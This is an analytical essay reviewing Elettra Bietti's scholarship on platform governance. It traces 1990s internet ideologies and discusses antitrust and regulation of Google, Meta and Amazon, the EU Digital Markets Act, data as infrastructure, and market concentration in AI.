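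The liberals replied that software already imposed rules on cyberspace. A seminar summary by Guarini Global, a programme at New York University's law school, names Joel Reidenberg and Lawrence Lessig as the leading figures. They argued that a program that prevents copying can constrain people as effectively as a statute that forbids it, an idea that became known as "code is law". Modern liberal proposals include self-regulation, data protection, competition law and public utility regulation, which would impose standing duties such as fair access. They also include fiduciary obligations, under which a platform would owe its users loyalty, much as a lawyer does to clients.

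A small group of critical thinkers thought both camps had overlooked commercial power, which was already governing the internet in practice. Their successors write critical accounts of how platforms govern today.

Bietti claims that the ideas that left platforms unregulated changed far less than the internet did. A network of many small participants became a set of services run by a few companies, but lawyers still thought of freedom mainly as the absence of restraint on individuals. This is how libertarian ideas survived, along with neoliberal ones, which treat markets and individual preferences as the normal way to organise social life.

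In an essay for ProMarket (2022), Bietti uses the dispute over free software and copyright as an example. In the 1980s Richard Stallman and others created a licence that let people reuse software as long as they passed on the same freedoms. Others wanted to free music and film from copyright too, and Barlow argued in 1994 that copyright was obsolete online. They opposed powerful companies such as AT&T and the Hollywood studios, but Google could also profit when people shared content freely, because it earned its money from attention and data. Bietti argues that the campaigners unintentionally helped to make the case for a new kind of private control, and that users lost whether Hollywood or YouTube won the fight between them.

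Bietti sees the same thinking in European and American privacy laws built around individual choice, and in the earlier view that companies should regulate themselves on bias in AI systems.

The scheme is useful, but its liberal category is very broad. It ranges from self-regulation to utility regulation, which takes away much of a company's freedom to set its own terms. The liberal view's survival is unsurprising if policies this different both count as derived from it.

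### Did the ideas cause the inaction?

Bietti makes the causal claim about ideas more strongly in some places than in others. The abstract of her 2021 talk at the Harvard Kennedy School describes 1990s ideas about freedom, power and law as "enabling" companies to consolidate their power. In the conclusion of an earlier draft of the *Genealogy*, Bietti (2021) says only that any such vision is "partly determinative" of what follows, and that people can still change course.

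The weaker claim is easier to defend. Her history shows that certain ideas came first and lasted, but this would also be true if they had merely accompanied decisions that politicians made for other reasons. Lobbying is the obvious rival explanation. *Regulatory capture's third face of power*, a journal article reposted on the blog slackfeed (2024), describes how lobbyists join policy networks and persuade officials that the public interest includes the companies' own. The lobbyists didn't need to bribe or threaten the officials, who at first had no agenda of their own on data and digital trade. Ideas matter a great deal in this account, but they influence policy because somebody pays to promote them. Bietti could accept much of it, since it relies on the kind of power that Lukes described. It would still change her history, because Barlow's declaration would then matter less than who found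 it convenient.

There is also some doubt about how dominant the libertarians were. *Inventing E-Regulation in the US, EU and East Asia*, a paper from 2001, describes their vision as resilient but says other, more powerful American models of regulation had gradually overtaken it. The legal scholar Katyal (2022) writes of "decades of muted, if not absent, regulation", which fairly describes what companies had to do. But in 1996 Congress shielded websites from liability for most of what their users post, and in 1998 it protected them from many copyright claims if they removed infringing material on request. These were decisions to help the industry, and a scholar of law and political economy has more reason than most to count them as regulation.

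Europe is a better test because it has had a general data protection law since 1995, based on fundamental rights and not on a wish to keep the state out. The same American companies still became dominant there. Either libertarian ideas were not needed for that outcome, or they were present in European law as well. Bietti takes the second view and points to the law's emphasis on individual control. But this emphasis is older than the movement she traces it to. Susser recounts that in 1973 an American government committee, worried about the government's own computerised records, defined privacy as individual control over information.

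The later history of the committee's principles partly supports Bietti's explanation. The 1973 version combined control for individuals with duties on record-keepers, such as ensuring that data was reliable for its intended use. When the FTC wrote its own version for websites in 2000, it dropped the concerns about reliability and specified purposes and concentrated on procedures for user control. By 2001 almost all websites had a privacy notice. Officials had kept the part of the principles that suited a market in data, at the height of enthusiasm for a self-governing internet. This doesn't establish whether they acted out of conviction or because of lobbying, but it does show that the range of options narrowed at about the time Bietti's explanation requires.

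## Antitrust, public utility rules and data as infrastructure

In her historical work, Bietti explains why regulators left platforms alone for so long, and in her articles on antitrust and data she considers what they should do now. She begins with the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who used the term "self-regulating market" for a system in which prices alone direct production and exchange. Like other law and political economy scholars, Bietti thinks such markets exist only because of law, so a government is still involved in the market when it declines to regulate Amazon.

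### Platforms as markets and as governors

In *Self-Regulating Platforms and Antitrust Justice*, Bietti observes that economists tend to see a platform as an efficient marketplace. Amazon, for example, makes it cheaper for readers and booksellers to find each other, so books cost less. Others see a platform as a governor, because Amazon decides what fees sellers pay and which products customers see, and can change those rules. Bietti thinks both descriptions are accurate, and that this changes what competition means. A rival cannot compete with Amazon's marketplace by selling on it, and has to build another marketplace.

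American antitrust law has mostly treated platforms as marketplaces. Since the 1970s the Chicago School, whose best-known legal writer was Robert Bork, has persuaded courts to judge companies by their effect on consumer welfare and to look for harm in higher prices or lower output. Under that test, a free service that people use for hours a day appears to do little harm.

Bietti's main example is *Ohio v. American Express*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2018. American Express charged shops a fee on every purchase and forbade them to steer customers towards cards with lower fees. The majority treated shops and cardholders as two sides of a single market. Shops paid more, but cardholders received rewards and the number of transactions grew, so the majority found no harm to competition. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, would have looked only at the shops and asked whether the ban protected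 American Express from cheaper rivals.

Bietti objects that neither opinion explains what power is in such a market. A platform can overcharge one group and use part of the money to keep another group loyal. She cites an antitrust complaint in which a senior Google employee said the company could "fall back on the sell-side" if advertising buyers pressed for lower prices.

Bietti expected the court's approach to make cases against technology companies harder to win, and the results so far are mixed. The majority confined its rule largely to platforms that carry out a single transaction between both sides, as a card payment does. The government has since won monopoly cases against Google over search and advertising technology. In the Technology Policy Institute's *After Google and Meta*, William Kovacic, a former head of the FTC, says the search case and the case against Meta over Instagram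 and WhatsApp both began in the last year of Donald Trump's first term. The FTC lost the Meta case in November 2025, when a judge counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors and found no current monopoly. That result fits Bietti's complaint that courts often define markets in ways that understate a platform's power, though TikTok's rise is also evidence that Meta had lost some power.

### What justice adds to efficiency

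Defenders of the consumer welfare test usually argue that antitrust should make the economy as large as possible and leave taxes to share out the gains. Economists call a change Kaldor–Hicks efficient if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. A merger that earns shareholders $100 million and costs customers $60 million is efficient in this sense even if the customers receive no compensation.

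Bietti's objection is that the compensation rarely arrives. She wants the law to shape how markets distribute wealth and power in the first place, and she calls the result "infrastructural justice". It has three parts:

- Cooperation, in which large companies have reasons to let smaller ones survive. The law might make monopoly so expensive that working with rivals' systems pays better.
- Reciprocity, which she takes from John Rawls's late work. Rawls thought that even a generous welfare state was unjust if a few people controlled most productive property.
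- Collective empowerment, meaning that the public has a say in decisions such as how much data companies collect.

The FTC's first complaint against Facebook described the harm to users as a lack of choice between social networks. Bietti would have the agency ask instead what people need a social network for, and whether they can meet that need without manipulation, discrimination or designs that encourage addiction.

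This better describes what bothers people about Facebook, but a judge would find it hard to apply. Justice and low prices can conflict. In *Brown Shoe*, a merger case from 1962, the Supreme Court accepted that protecting small businesses might sometimes mean higher prices, and a poor customer could reasonably ask why that was just. Bietti does not say how a court should weigh the interests of small businesses against those of customers. She may do so in "Rawlsian Antitrust", which Northeastern University School of Law lists as forthcoming. Her questions are easier for a legislature or a regulator to answer, since either can decide what a service owes the public before anyone sues.

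### Breaking up and regulating at the same time

In *Experimentalism in Digital Platform Markets* (2024), which follows Google's regulation from 1998 to 2022, Bietti argues that legislators do not have to choose between breaking up large platforms and regulating them. Antitrust is known for intervening after the harm and then leaving the market alone, and public utility regulation for preserving a monopoly and supervising it, but Bietti thinks the two are converging. She classifies the available measures by whether they apply before or after the harm, and by whether they spread power among more companies or leave it concentrated under supervision.

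The rule against self-preferencing draws on both antitrust and public utility regulation. In 2017, after an investigation of almost seven years, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion under ordinary competition law for placing its own shopping service above rival services in search results. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) now gives the largest platforms a standing duty not to rank their own services more favourably than similar ones, and to rank on fair and non-discriminatory terms. Railways and telephone companies have long had a duty not to discriminate, but the DMA uses it for the antitrust aim of giving rivals a chance to compete.

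American bills also combine the two approaches. The AMERICA Act would make the largest advertising companies sell parts of their business and impose duties towards customers on somewhat smaller ones. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act resembles the DMA. *When rare bipartisanship threatens US tech leadership* (2026), a hostile commentary in the Washington Examiner, reports that the bill stalled in the Senate in 2022 and that Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar have reintroduced it.

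Bietti contrasts this approach with *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), in which the Supreme Court said that antitrust adds little where a regulator already polices competition. She is right that the opinion encouraged treating antitrust and regulation as substitutes. But she overstates the holding when she writes that a claimant had to find conduct outside the telecommunications statute. The statute expressly preserved antitrust claims, and Verizon won mainly because antitrust law did not require it to help its rivals in the way the claimant wanted.

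Opponents of the DMA think the convergence gives regulators too much freedom. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an industry-friendly think tank, objects that the Commission no longer has to prove that a practice does harm or consider whether it is efficient, and that there is no external standard for judging success. Lambert (2022), in *Addressing Big Tech's Market Power*, also prefers antitrust cases, arguing that conduct rules and agency oversight carry a greater risk of error and of capture by industry.

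The point about a yardstick is serious for Bietti because she wants regulators to experiment, which means trying measures, learning from the results and revising them. In *How Not to Regulate Digital Platforms*, a 2023 post on the Law and Political Economy Project's blog, she bases this regulatory experimentalism on three ideas. Regulators should learn from past mistakes, such as the failure to prevent the digital economy from becoming more centralised. They should also care about who controls infrastructure, and combine tools from different branches of law without letting companies' interests set the limits.

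For an agency dealing with self-preferencing, this might mean imposing a ranking rule, checking after two years whether rivals had gained customers, and moving to a break-up if they had not. Bietti does not describe such a procedure or say which results would count as failure. The DMA comes closer, because it requires the Commission to evaluate the law every three years. Ranking rules also suit experiments better than break-ups do, because a regulator can withdraw a rule that turns out badly but can hardly undo a break-up.

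### Gowder's case for keeping platforms whole

Bietti wrote that post in reply to Paul Gowder, a law professor at Northwestern University who would leave the companies intact and give the public a role in governing them. In *Dismantle or Democratize Big Tech?*, Gowder accepts that break-ups can help where a company's interests conflict with the public's, as on privacy. But he argues that those interests often align on hate speech and disinformation, and that large companies have more money, data and language skills to deal with the problem. They also risk losing advertisers, as YouTube did when it faced boycotts in 2017 and 2019. By contrast, Parler, a small social network with a niche audience, ignored Amazon's pleas to act on violent threats before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

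Gowder thinks companies fail partly because they don't know enough. When military propaganda against the Rohingya spread on Facebook in Myanmar, local people had no effective way to warn the company. Gowder imagines giving a group of ordinary Burmese people, including Rohingya, an emergency brake on the distribution of posts in their country. Companies also sacrifice their long-term interests. Amazon's own-brand staff used other sellers' data even though the company had forbidden it. Citizen juries with no stake in the profits might resist such temptations better. In *Platform Democracy Now!* (2023), a chapter of the book the post is based on, Gowder proposes several layers of councils that would both make rules and judge cases.

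Bietti objects that governing a platform through user councils treats the company as if it were a state and overlooks how it makes money. Each user deals with the platform separately, through an individual contract and a personalised feed, so users have little chance to organise. Councils would give them a voice, but the owners would still decide what everyone saw and how to profit from the platform. She concludes that serious democracy is incompatible with keeping the companies intact.

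The propaganda on Facebook in Myanmar is a difficult case for both Bietti and Gowder. Facebook was already enormous and still failed to notice it, so size did not give the company the local knowledge that Gowder wants to use. But a smaller Facebook might have had even fewer people who could read Burmese, and Bietti does not explain how a break-up would have stopped the propaganda. Gowder's emergency brake is the more practical response to that danger.

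Her stronger point is about who would make Facebook install the brake. Gowder concedes that corporate leaders may refuse, so he wants governments to pressure them, with antitrust in a supporting role. That brings his position close to hers, and he even welcomes the prospect of "platform socialism". Bietti's own rule that no regulatory tool excludes another also counts against her conclusion. An experimentalist could separate Amazon's shop from its marketplace, try citizen juries at Facebook, and see which did more good.

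### Data as part of a larger system

Bietti's *Data is Infrastructure*, a 2024 draft published in *Theoretical Inquiries in Law* in 2025, is also about control over infrastructure. She argues that companies seldom sell data. They mostly use it internally to profile people, train models, make predictions and improve products, and then sell the products or advertising. She therefore sees data as inseparable from the protocols, algorithms, semiconductors and platform interfaces through which companies collect and use it. Because data also has collective functions, she wants regulation in the public interest.

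In an essay for ProMarket, Bietti explains why she doubts the usual remedies of data sharing, data separation and individual control. She argues that a company's ability to keep turning behaviour into data matters more than the amount it holds on a given day. If a regulator makes the company share a database, the copy may lose its value outside the system that produced it, or have different consequences for privacy. Separation has a similar weakness. When the Commission allowed Google to buy Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, it required Google to keep users' health data apart from its advertising data, but Google still acquired the devices and the ability to collect more. Giving individuals control fails, as consent does, because users cannot see enough of the system to decide well.

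Bietti also rejects the idea that privacy is simply a matter of product quality, which companies would improve if they had to compete. A Fitbit that collects more data costs more than a simpler one, which shows that people will pay for features that depend on surveillance, but not that they want the surveillance.

*Confronting Data Inequality*, which began as a background paper for the World Bank's *World Development Report 2021* and on which Bietti commented, had made part of this argument earlier. It suggests that differentiated and conditional access to data may help. Yang and Yan (2026), in *From Privacy to Infrastructure Regulation*, draw on Bietti but are less critical of existing law. They think the GDPR already works in part as infrastructure regulation, because it governs how organisations handle data whether or not the data is private. Chinese courts that confused data protection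 with privacy dismissed cases because the information was not private. Yang and Yan want less reliance on individual control and more on institutional accountability and independent oversight. A legislature could act on these proposals more easily than on Bietti's general call for public uses of data.

### The Google search remedies

The US case against Google over search is a good test of Bietti's view. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly, largely through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google paid $26.3 billion for such placements in 2021. The defaults brought it more users, whose searches and clicks improved its results. The better results and extra revenue then helped it pay for more defaults.

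The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. Judge Mehta refused to order the sale in September 2025, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. He banned exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, but let Google keep paying for default placement. Google must give qualified competitors some data from its search index and about how users interact with results. It must also give them search results for a limited time while they build their own systems. Google appealed in January 2026.

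Under Bietti's framework, this order has a gap. A competitor that receives the data still needs servers, engineers and a way to reach users, while Google keeps Chrome, Android and the money to outbid it for the default position on an iPhone. But the order is broader than the data-sharing remedies she criticises, because it also covers distribution and gives rivals temporary use of a working search engine. Her doubts about data sharing will look too strong if rivals win many users on those terms. Otherwise, the case for a sale of Chrome will be better than it was in 2025. Politico judged in its report on the ruling, which ICLE excerpts in *It's Google's World. Regulators are Just Living In It*, that a break-up had become much harder to imagine.

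The industry objects that Google will have less reason to invest if it must hand over what its investment produced. *Ensuring Antitrust Actually Promotes Competition in the Digital Economy* (Prince, Sokol and Zhu, 2025), published by a trade association to which Google belongs, emphasises sustained investment in research and development and calls regulators' approach increasingly radical. Forced sharing does weaken the incentive to invest, but less for clicks that Google obtained through unlawful contracts than for an algorithm it invented.

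### Is "infrastructure" too loose?

Scholars in many fields now write about infrastructure without agreeing on a definition, and some complain that the term has become a buzzword. Others like its loose meaning because it lets them connect things that specialists study separately.

The breadth of the term "infrastructure" lets Bietti connect chips to privacy policies. But a term that covers data, protocols, algorithms, semiconductors and interfaces excludes very little of what a technology company owns, and it doesn't help a regulator decide where to start. It also implies a remedy before anyone has argued for it, because people expect the state to guarantee fair access to roads and electricity. Fair access would help a search engine that competes with Google, but it wouldn't help someone who objects to being tracked, and it might only mean that more companies track them.

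Her work on attention is more specific about what should change. In *The Data-Attention Imperative*, forthcoming in the *Florida Law Review*, Bietti describes a spiral in which time online produces data that helps companies design products that keep people online longer. Her account covers social media and AI companions such as Replika and Character.AI. An abstract from February 2024 mostly set out the problem, but the later version proposes design changes, taxes and legal reform to slow digital services down and protect time offline, which she calls a collective good. Critics could again object that this is paternalistic, this time toward adults who enjoy using their phones. Her best reply is that one person can't easily leave a service that all their friends use.

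### Concentration in AI

Bietti treated President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI as an example of experimentalism in government. In *Seven Reactions to Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, she wrote that critics could call it incoherent, but that it was also a pragmatic attempt to try many things at once. The order still relied on self-regulation and technical tools, but it also encouraged the FTC to act against concentrated control of chips, data and cloud services. She called the lack of a coherent vision both a blessing and a curse. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone could learn whether coherence would emerge, and the experiment may have been too short to teach much.

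Nikolas Guggenberger, writing in the same collection, raises a difficulty for anyone who wants less concentrated AI markets. A government should want many developers if the main danger is abuse of power, but it might want a few tightly controlled ones if AI could cause a catastrophe. In her work on platforms, Bietti assumes that private power is dangerous, and she says much less about cases where spreading a technology is itself dangerous.

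By 2025 Bietti had become more definite about market concentration. In a passage from *Data is Infrastructure* that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes, she argues that it is "almost a certainty" because generative AI depends on very large datasets and a great deal of computing power, storage and advanced chips.

In late 2026, several developers are competing to build the leading models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) examines this gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Prices are also falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI (September 2026) finds the pace unmatched.

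This rules out a monopoly in models for now, but a market with several strong competitors can still be concentrated. The 2023 US merger guidelines measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage shares, and classify a market as highly concentrated if the total is above 1,800. Three companies with a third of the market each would score about 3,333, and even five equal companies would score 2,000. Falling costs don't show that the market is competitive either, since better chips and software would lower costs under a monopoly too.

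Her prediction looks stronger for the inputs to AI. Reacting to Biden's order in 2023, Salomé Viljoen noted that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had 65 per cent of the cloud computing market, and that much of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI would take the form of computing time. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that growing requirements for chips, data and electricity favour companies that already control several layers of the digital economy. Users of an open-weight model still depend on such companies if they have to rent the computers to run it.

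*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) proposes a rule for this situation that borrows from antitrust and utility law. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, and many businesses now build products on models that another company runs. The rule would require the provider to give these businesses equal quality of service, disclose how it routes their requests, and deal on fair and non-discriminatory terms. It would matter most to a business whose supplier also sells a competing product, as was the case for Google's shopping rivals.
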